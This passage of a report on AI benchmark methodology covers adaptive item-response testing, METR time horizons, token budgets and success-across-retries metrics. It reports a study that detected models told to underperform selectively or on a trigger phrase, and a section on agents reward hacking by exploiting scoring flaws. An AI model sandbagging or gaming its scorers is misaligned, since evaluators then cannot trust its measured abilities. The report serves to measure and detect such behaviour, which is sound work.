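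The adaptive test's average error, converted back to percentages, was 2.0 points on HellaSwag and 4.8 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. With 100 random items, the average errors were 2.4 and 4.9 points. The adaptive test therefore matched random sampling with fewer items, but an error of 4.8 points is too large for ranking similar models.

Several newer methods aim to save more:

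- Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, stop testing once models are clearly separated from one another, which frees effort for close competitors. This used 32% fewer items than adaptive tests of fixed length and cost 39% less.
- *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) adds the length of a model's written reasoning to its right and wrong answers, and needs fewer items than standard item response theory.
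- Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted the approach to coding agents, for which a full run of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500. They predicted a new agent's ability from earlier results for its language model and its scaffold. This starting estimate was as accurate as one from about ten random tasks. By about 40 tasks, adaptive and random selection were equally accurate.

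The advantage of adaptive selection also shrank on safety tests as the number of items grew. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, studied 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. On three of these, ten adaptive items predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 25 items, the reduction in error was 4% to 21%, and with 50, random sampling did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

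Hofmann and colleagues still found a large benefit at 500 items, probably because the two groups measured different things. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues predicted the percentage correct on a whole benchmark, including the items an adaptive test skips. A random sample estimates that percentage directly. An adaptive test is better suited to estimating ability, and its advantage in predicting a benchmark score is mostly limited to very short tests.

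### How much of a benchmark a strong system can skip

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, applied item response theory to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Few items had a difficulty above 1.0, while the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 from late 2024, had abilities well above 3.0. At a discrimination of 1.5, an item whose difficulty is two units below a model's ability provides less than a fifth of the information of an item whose difficulty equals it. Almost all of the items would be at least that far below the abilities of the strongest models.

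Extra items did not make up for the poor match. Zhou and colleagues compared benchmark rankings of strong models with rankings based on human preferences. The rank correlation was 0.24 with all the items and 0.90 with only the 1,000 most informative. For seven models, those correlations correspond to the two rankings agreeing on the order of 13 and 20 of the 21 pairs, respectively.

The result is striking but fragile, because the study had only 12 models, whose answers were also used to choose the items. Zhou and colleagues estimated four parameters for each item from 12 right-or-wrong answers, which is very little evidence.

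For their HellaSwag question bank, Li and colleagues removed questions that nearly every model got right and questions that had little relation to overall scores. This left about 5,600 of the original 10,042.

### What a shortened test cannot see

Comparing two close systems is easier when both answer the same items, as Singh's compressed models showed. Adaptive tests lose much of this advantage. In Li and colleagues' experiments, two models typically shared only 11% to 23% of their items. The item response model corrects for differences in difficulty, but it cannot use the tendency of related systems to miss the same particular questions. An evaluator comparing two close systems may do better to choose one set of well-matched items and give it to both.

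A single ability estimate also hides a system's strengths and weaknesses. A 40-item test cannot cover all 57 MMLU subjects, so it would miss changes like Llama 3.1's gains in law and losses in physics. A single number can be misleading in safety testing, where Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. They identified three separate abilities and built a 25-item test for each.

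Short adaptive tests also lack the surprising answers that can expose manipulation. A system that fails easy items but passes hard ones has an implausible pattern of results, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed some models to be especially cautious during a test only in their weakest category of harm, and others only when a trigger phrase appeared. A check for implausible patterns caught 90% of the models given the category instruction and 97% of those given the trigger instruction, with a false-positive rate of 10%.

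That check used 196 items of varied difficulty. An adaptive test concentrates on items that a system has about an even chance of getting right. Neither result is surprising on those items, so they would provide much less evidence for the same check. If a full safety benchmark does not predict how a system behaves in real use, ten items that reproduce its score will not either.

### When the item bank misleads

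Adaptive tests depend on item parameters estimated from other models, and these estimates are often unreliable. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions and found that methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve.

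Choosing the items that look most informative makes this worse, because some of them look good only by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and used the first half to pick the 25 most discriminating items on AdvBench, a test of refusing harmful requests. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Adding statistical assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised the figure to 68%.

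An item bank calibrated on older models is also less accurate for newer ones. When Li and colleagues calibrated a science test on models released before May 2024 and applied it to later ones, the average error in estimated ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126. Zhang and colleagues found that predictions from short tests became much worse for models stronger than those in the calibration data, and these stronger models are the ones evaluators most want to measure.

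*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts a new model's scores on entire benchmarks, found that a few fresh results from the new model improved the predictions more than adding more old models to the data.

Leaked items cause a different error. If a question and its answer were in a model's training data, a right answer is weak evidence of ability. Zhou and colleagues found many items with unusually high guessing rates, which may indicate leaks, although multiple-choice questions also raise guessing rates.

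When a model answers an item correctly because the item has leaked, an adaptive test moves on to harder items. If some of those have leaked too, the ability estimate stays too high. Suppose a model has memorised a fifth of the items at every level of difficulty. With a discrimination of 1.5, the estimate settles about 0.34 units above the true ability. This bias is larger than the standard error of 0.3 from 20 items matched to the model's ability, and a longer test would not reduce it.

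Tasks with several steps can break the model's assumption that answers are independent once ability is fixed. If a test has 20 coding tasks, each with five checks that a system passes or fails together, an evaluator who counts the checks as 100 separate items would report a standard error of 0.13 when the true figure is 0.3. Ge and colleagues avoid this by scoring each task as one item, which ignores partial progress.

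The last problem arises when a new system is better than every model used for calibration. As Hofmann and colleagues point out, items that none of those models solved all receive the same maximum difficulty, even if some are much harder than others. An adaptive test soon reaches these items and then has no basis for choosing between them. If the system solves them all, the evaluator learns only that its ability exceeds the difficulty assigned to the hardest items. To estimate it more precisely, the evaluator has to find or build harder tasks.

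## How long the tasks must be to separate the strongest systems

An evaluator who builds harder tasks needs to know how hard they are before any AI system has solved one. METR estimates difficulty by timing people. A task that takes an expert forty hours ranks above one that takes twenty, even if every AI system fails at both, so human time can rank tasks that item response theory would leave tied at the top of its scale. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses this idea to score AI agents by their 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time.

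### From timed people to a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR estimates that using ordinary averages would make the recorded times about 25% longer across the whole suite.

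Before the main test, METR tries a new model on a small practice set to choose a scaffold and fix failures that have nothing to do with ability. It then runs the agent six times on every task, and a program scores each run. To these results METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape that item response theory uses:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. α is higher for more capable agents, and β sets how much the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. P is 50% when log₂ t = α/β, and that value of t is the time horizon.

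The arithmetic is simplest when β is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Each doubling of task length then halves the odds of success, so the odds equal the horizon divided by the task length. For an agent with an eight-hour horizon, this gives:

| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 48 to 1 | 98% |
| 2 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 32 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

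An eight-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often take it to mean that the agent can work alone for eight hours. An agent might need only one or two hours for a task that takes a person eight. An agent that worked for a week without finishing anything would have a horizon close to zero.

A manager also cannot safely hand over every task shorter than eight hours. Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and the agent in the table reaches that level only on tasks of about ten minutes. The task lengths are based on how long the work takes people who are new to the problem, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. An employee who knows the code might finish an "eight-hour" task much faster.

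METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which would be two hours for the agent in the table. It is weaker evidence than it looks because the fitted curve has only two parameters and cannot fit short and long tasks separately. If an agent improves only on very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the agent does no worse on shorter tasks.

METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length. Almost none of those tasks could be faulty, because if errors made 2% of them impossible, no system could score above 98%, and every system's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

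### Why a long task has to hang together

METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because several people could split the work. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the same objection applies to many tasks that look long. In Cotra's examples, several people couldn't usefully divide an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last. A simple browser game that takes a day to build has recognisable parts, but whoever writes the game's rules keeps having to change the graphics. A month-long project is fairly easy to divide, and projects that take years of labour nearly always need dividing.

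If most large projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks, then agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

Human hours may therefore become a poorer guide to difficulty as tasks get longer. A 400-hour task may demand more sustained understanding than a 40-hour one, or just more routine work. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring the calendar time that a large team would need instead. Only tasks that people can do in parallel would be shorter by this measure.

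### How a suite runs out of range

Tasks that are far too easy for two agents carry little Fisher information, so they provide little evidence about which agent is better. The next table uses the simple curve to show the size of this effect for agents with horizons of 16 and 32 hours. The last column gives the number of tasks each agent would need to attempt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming that the agents are given separate tasks and attempt each task once.

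| Task length | Success, 16-hour horizon | Success, 32-hour horizon | Tasks per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98.5% | 99.2% | 3,100 |
| 1 hour | 94% | 97% | 820 |
| 4 hours | 80% | 89% | 260 |
| 16 hours | 50% | 67% | 130 |

Version 1.1 of METR's suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If all 31 took exactly 16 hours, a comparison of this kind would miss a doubling of the horizon almost three-quarters of the time. METR misses fewer because it gives every agent the same tasks and runs each task six times. The other 197 tasks add little to the comparison, since both agents would pass most of them.

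Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest agents in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test suite contained 19 software engineering tasks that METR expected to take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

The upper end of the interval is so high because only a few failures limit it. METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It redraws task families, tasks and runs at random from its data, with repeats allowed, and refits the curve each time. In a simplified version that redraws only those 19 tasks, about one redraw in eleven contains two or fewer of the five that Opus 4.6 never solved. With so few failures left, the curve can cross 50% at almost any length, although the many successes on shorter tasks still limit how low the horizon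 can go.

METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours dates from May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart.

Near the top of a suite, the estimated horizon also depends on how steeply the success curve falls as tasks get longer. An agent might succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks and have attempted nothing longer. If each doubling of length halves its odds of success, its 50% horizon is 16 hours. If each doubling cuts the odds by only a third, the horizon is 43 hours. The four-hour results fit both curves equally well.

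A correction by METR shows how much analysis choices can affect time horizon estimates. On 3 March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a statistical fit. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

A few tasks can also have a large effect on the measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but received a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model failed every task lasting two to four hours, but that range had only six samples, most of them from hacking exercises. AI companies treat hacking as a dangerous skill, so the model may have failed those tasks more because of their subject than their length.

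Replacing part of the suite also changed the apparent speed of progress. When METR moved from version 1.0 to 1.1, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This made the trend since 2023 steeper, and the doubling time for horizons fell from 165 days to 131. The new estimates mostly lay within the old confidence intervals. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

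METR released longer tasks with its update of 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more of them are open-ended. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

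If a working week is 40 hours, the most informative tasks for such an agent take roughly 10 to 160 hours, where the simple curve puts its chance of success between 80% and 20%. About 130 tasks of 40 hours each would be enough to tell that agent from one with twice its horizon, but calibrating them by having four people attempt each task would take 20,800 hours, or ten years of full-time work. The tasks would also soon become less informative. After a little over seven months at the current pace, the leading horizon would be four times as long, and detecting another doubling with 40-hour tasks would take 260 of them.

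### How errors in the human times carry over

METR lacks measured times for most of its longest tasks because timing people is expensive. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of tasks in the whole suite have no valid human time, and METR uses an expert's estimate for these. The tasks that people did attempt typically had about four attempts each.

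METR's original analysis treats the time humans take on each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for the uncertainty in those times. This widened the confidence intervals on the time horizons by only 14%, because random errors on individual tasks partly cancel.

Errors that all go in the same direction distort the estimates more. If METR's recruits as a group were faster or slower than a typical expert by as much as individuals usually differ in speed, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

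METR also leaves out failed human attempts, saying that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. If someone gives up after six hours, the task would have taken that person more than six hours, so ignoring the attempt makes the task look shorter than it is. Including the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis.

The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every agent's horizon is too short by that factor, so the ratio between an old agent's horizon and a new one's stays the same.

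That protection disappears if the size of the error depends on the length of the task. If METR's one-hour tasks really take an hour but its "16-hour" tasks take only eight, progress from the first to the second would look like four doublings when there had been three, and a measured doubling time of four months would really be more than five. A colleague of the METR researcher who wrote METR's notes on limitations has raised this worry about 2025, when agents first reached task lengths for which most times were only estimates. ErnestScribbler identifies a similar bias but could not test for it without more data from METR. If stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows.

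Many of these errors matter less when the goal is to separate two current systems. Both systems attempt the same tasks, so underestimating how long those tasks take lowers both systems' measured horizons. The measured horizons may be 20 and 40 hours when the true ones are 30 and 60, but the systems are still in the right order.

### Where longer does not mean harder

The time horizon also depends on the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their first alternative replaced log₂ t in the formula with f(log₂ t), a flexible curve that was fitted to the data but could never decrease. Their second also allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and related tasks to resemble one another.

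To compare the methods, they divided the 79 families of tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their baseline was a version of METR's curve with the same slope for every system, which scored better than METR's standard version on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. Both new methods scored better than the baseline on all 12.

The fitted curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so METR's half-hour tasks are, on average, barely harder for AI than its two-minute ones. A system that can just manage two-minute tasks needs only a slight improvement to manage half-hour tasks, a fifteenfold increase in its horizon. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

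This matters most for older systems such as GPT-4, which has a horizon of about four minutes. Most of the gain in accuracy came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the strongest agents passed that range long ago. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, those scores were almost identical to the estimates on METR's chart, so the chart seems to measure software ability well even where its labels in minutes are doubtful.

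There could be another flat stretch beyond the roughly 30 hours that the 228 tasks cover. If difficulty levels off between, say, one week and one month, an evaluator could spend years of expert time on month-long tasks that separate the strongest systems no better than week-long ones. Evaluators can check for this by plotting each new task's difficulty for AI against the time it takes humans, as Nguyen and Fithian recommend.

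Outside METR's suite, the link between time and difficulty is often weaker. METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on video understanding tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict model success, though price should roughly follow the hours of work. A model's horizon can also vary widely between kinds of work. On tasks that require using a computer through its screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, partly because the models' visual perception was poor.

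Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which also makes "80% success" ambiguous. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* explains that it could refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to one drawn at random. Suppose the agent with an eight-hour horizon has an 80% chance of success on a two-hour task of average difficulty, and its odds of success are about a seventh as high on a task one standard deviation harder. Its chance on a random two-hour task is then below 80%, because harder tasks lower its chance more than easier ones raise it. For random tasks, its success rate reaches 80% only at a length of about 50 minutes.

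According to the critique, METR's figure is roughly the figure for an average task. Nguyen and Fithian treat it as the figure for a random task, which seems right because METR fits its curve to the pooled results without a separate term for each task's difficulty. The random-task figure is also more useful to someone deciding what to delegate, who seldom knows in advance which tasks are hard.

Six runs of one long task are a poor substitute for even a few different long tasks, partly because repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. If every run were independent given a task's length, the figure would be about 60%.

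### When an agent cheats

An agent can sometimes pass a task without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models, keywords and manual checks to find runs that may involve reward hacking, and several people review those runs before deciding whether to change their scores. For version 1.1, METR removed 15 tasks and revised 53, partly because some tasks were easy to exploit.

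Cheating does the most harm at the top of the range, where there are few tasks and honest successes are less common. Consider an invented case in which an agent makes 20 runs on 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in eight, fails honestly in six and cheats in six. On the simple curve, its horizon depends heavily on what the evaluator does with the last six:

| Treatment of the six cheating runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
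|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 11 hours |
| Leave them out | 57% | 21 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | 37 hours |

Counting runs in which the agent took a shortcut as successes is hard to defend, because they produce no usable work. Counting them as failures makes sense if the question is how much human labour the agent can replace today. But this may underestimate the agent's ability, since it might have been able to complete some of those tasks honestly. A safety tester who wants to know the most an agent could achieve would then report too low a figure.

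Leaving out the cheating runs assumes that the agent cheats equally often on tasks it could and could not solve. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs overstate its ability. The evaluator can avoid choosing how to count the cheating runs by closing the loophole and running the tasks again, but this takes more time and may reveal another loophole. Until then, the evaluator needs to report all three figures for the horizon, because the gap between 11 and 37 hours is larger than the gap between many pairs of competing systems.

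### Long tasks that a program can score, and work that needs judgment

Some agents have completed projects far longer than their measured horizons. When Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours, Cotra noted that agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler and converted a large game to run on a different system. These projects would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but Cotra judged that agents already had horizons of more than a hundred hours on software tasks with extremely precise specifications.

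A precise specification lets an agent check its own work and correct its mistakes. Two tasks that take humans equally long can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, depending on how clearly it can tell whether it is succeeding. A suite of mainly well-specified long tasks will produce longer horizons than a suite of vaguer ones.

METR's November update included some vaguer tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

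One reason for the gap is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a program can check the answer. The tasks that are easiest to score in a test are therefore also the easiest to train on. The METR researcher acknowledges in the notes on limitations that this makes it hard to build automatically scored tasks that do not overestimate real-world performance. Human graders can assess vaguer tasks, but they bring back the problem of judges who favour particular systems, and they take a long time to read the output of a week-long project.

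Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that there is an enormous gap between benchmark horizons and horizons on work inside AI companies. Naam compared benchmark-based estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published on the same models' performance on internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest systems in September 2026, Naam put the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes.

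The direction of this finding is credible, since OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. The size is less certain because Naam's benchmark horizons are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than measured directly by METR.

Impossible tasks could also explain part of the gap. METR checks its tasks before using them, but an employee may ask for something that nobody could do with the information provided. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent needs to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the simple curve, its 80% horizon is then a sixteenth of its 50% horizon instead of a quarter. If 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon at all. A comparison at 50% would be less sensitive to this.

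In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Even the two models that top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores, fell short.

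## How much time and computation to allow per attempt

An agent that fails a forty-hour task may be unable to do it, or the evaluator may have stopped it too soon. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who capped attempts at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completed attacks, however many times each model tried.

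Token caps matter more as tasks get longer. AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. A task that takes people ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A single cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that best separate the strongest systems.

### When the budget decides the ranking

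Suppose System A scores 40% with 1 million tokens per attempt and gains 4 points each time the budget doubles. System B scores 30% at the same budget but gains 7 points per doubling.

| Tokens per attempt | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 30% |
| 4 million | 48% | 44% |
| 10 million | 53% | 53% |
| 32 million | 60% | 65% |
| 128 million | 68% | 79% |

The two systems' true scores are equal at a budget of about 10 million tokens, so testing more items there would not reveal a difference. Detecting A's lead with 80% probability would take about 350 separate items per system at 1 million tokens, and detecting B's lead with the same probability would take about 250 at 128 million. Both findings would be correct, but they would seem contradictory to anyone who did not know the budgets.

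In METR's RE-Bench (2024), a set of machine learning research tasks, the best AI agents outscored human experts when both had two hours per task, but the experts outscored the agents when both had 32 hours. The 32 hours were a total over several attempts, with only the best attempt counted, so the comparison did not show what either could do in 32 hours of continuous work.

Agents have improved a great deal since then, and the crossing point has probably moved. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on research tasks with checkable results. The main evidence came from a constrained version of NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) had also used this version to test Claude Opus 5.5. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate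 AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

The ranking of two language models can also depend on the token limit. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four models on three reasoning benchmarks with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens, and the ranking changed on all three. On 3% to 19% of the questions, accuracy fell as the limit rose, even after they accounted for answers that the limit had cut off. Agents can use thousands of times as many tokens on one task as these limits allow.

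### How much larger budgets add

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of token budget on six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When the record of a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer was right.

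| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
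| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Raising the budget above its usual level improved software engineering scores only a little, because evaluators already use large budgets for those tests. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. HealthBench scores barely moved, although the largest budget was about 600 times the usual one. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

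The gains also depend on a generous scoring rule. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was right, so the measured success rate could never fall as runs continued. A user without an answer key would have to choose one submission. When the researchers scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it.

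Models do better on hacking tasks when given very large token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated network attacks by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

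In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further point takes more tokens than the last. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, and the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

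Irregular proposes choosing the budget cap with the lowest cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 100 attempts produce 10 successes for $200 under a low cap, 40 for $600 under a medium one and 50 for $1,000 under a high one. The cost per success is $20, $15 and $20, respectively. The medium cap is best for someone buying finished work, but it is too low for a safety tester who wants to know the most a model can do, because the success rate is still rising at the cap with the lowest cost per success.

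### Whether stronger systems gain more

Newer models usually gain more from a larger budget than older ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving. Newer models solved harder problems and solved them more consistently, but they saved tokens on only four of the six benchmarks in that part of the analysis.

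A low token cap can make progress look slower than it is. When AISI raised the cap on its hacking tasks from 2.5 to 50 million tokens, one recent model's 80% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. Among leading models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper under the higher cap, so a doubling time of four months under the low cap would be two and a half months under the high one.

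The curves of successive models thus tend to spread apart, so crossings are less of a worry. In AISI's simulated network attacks, newer models also outperformed older ones at fixed budgets. A short test would have ranked the models correctly but understated the gap between them, making it harder to detect. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

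A large budget can also hide a difference between models if the tasks are too easy. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest hacking tasks every time with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved only five of them every time. Without the cap, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth on every attempt too. The cap had revealed a difference in how many tokens the models needed. AISI keeps it partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate time horizons.

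### Measuring the time to reach a given score

An evaluator can fix a score and compare how long each system takes to reach it, instead of fixing the budget and comparing scores. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this method. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each person to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

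A manager can use that number more easily than a difference in script speed, because it is a saving in working time. But the speed-up depends on the score the evaluator picks as the target. In the example of Systems A and B, B needs 19.5 million tokens to match A's score at 32 million, a speed-up of 1.6 times. To match A's score at 128 million, B needs 43 million, a speed-up of three times. If Opus 4.6 users had nearly stopped improving by the eighth hour, even a small advantage in the quality of results would appear as a large saving in time.

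An evaluator who leaves out attempts that never reach the target will make the system look faster than it is, just as METR's human times look shorter when it ignores people who gave up. The evaluator should instead record each failed attempt as taking longer than the time allowed. METR's pilot counted only active human hours, so its speed-up does not measure savings in tokens or computing costs. The pilot covered a single task, and the speed-up could be quite different on work that is harder to check.

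### One success in five attempts, or five in five

Allowing several attempts raises the question of what counts as success. In AISI's tests with up to 100 million tokens, a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 60% and attempts are independent, then over five attempts:

- the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%;
- the chance that all five succeed is 0.6⁵, or 8%.

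The 99% chance of at least one success matters to an attacker who can keep trying, while the 8% chance that every attempt succeeds matters to a company that wants to run the same job every day without supervision. A single success among many attempts is useful only if someone can recognise which attempt worked, which is easy when the goal is to break into a computer and hard when it is to give sound medical advice.

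Ten attempts give a much better estimate of the chance of at least one success in five than of the chance of all five succeeding. With 6 successes in 10, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 26% to 88%. Across that interval, the chance of at least one success in five ranges from 78% to almost 100%, while the chance of all five succeeding ranges from 0.1% to 52%.

The choice of measure also affects how far apart two systems appear. Success rates of 5% and 10% become 23% and 41% if only one of five attempts must succeed. Rates of 90% and 95% become 59% and 77% if all five must succeed. The wider gaps add no evidence, because the evaluator calculates them from the same runs.

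An average of 60% across a benchmark can come from very different mixtures of tasks. Agents tend to pass some tasks every time and fail others every time, as METR found with GPT-5.

| How a 60% average arises | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 60% chance | 99% | 8% |
| 40% of tasks always succeed, 20% never do, and 40% succeed half the time | 79% | 41% |
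| 60% of tasks always succeed and 40% never do | 60% | 60% |

An evaluator who puts the benchmark average into the formulas will therefore overstate the value of retrying and understate how dependable the agent is. Calculating both chances for each task and then averaging them avoids this. McFadyen and colleagues used a standard between the two measures, counting a task as solvable only if the model succeeded in at least two runs, to exclude a single lucky result.

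### Telling a limit of ability from a spent budget

The record of each run shows why it ended. When McFadyen and colleagues gave no feedback on answers, about a third of Terminal-Bench runs used up the 10 million tokens allowed. On the other four benchmarks, at least 92% of runs ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, so a higher token cap alone would not have changed those runs.

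A model that repeats a wrong answer may still be able to find the right one. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers raised scores by 25 points when they learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9 when they did not. Without that feedback, many of the models that stopped had tokens left but no reason to try something else.

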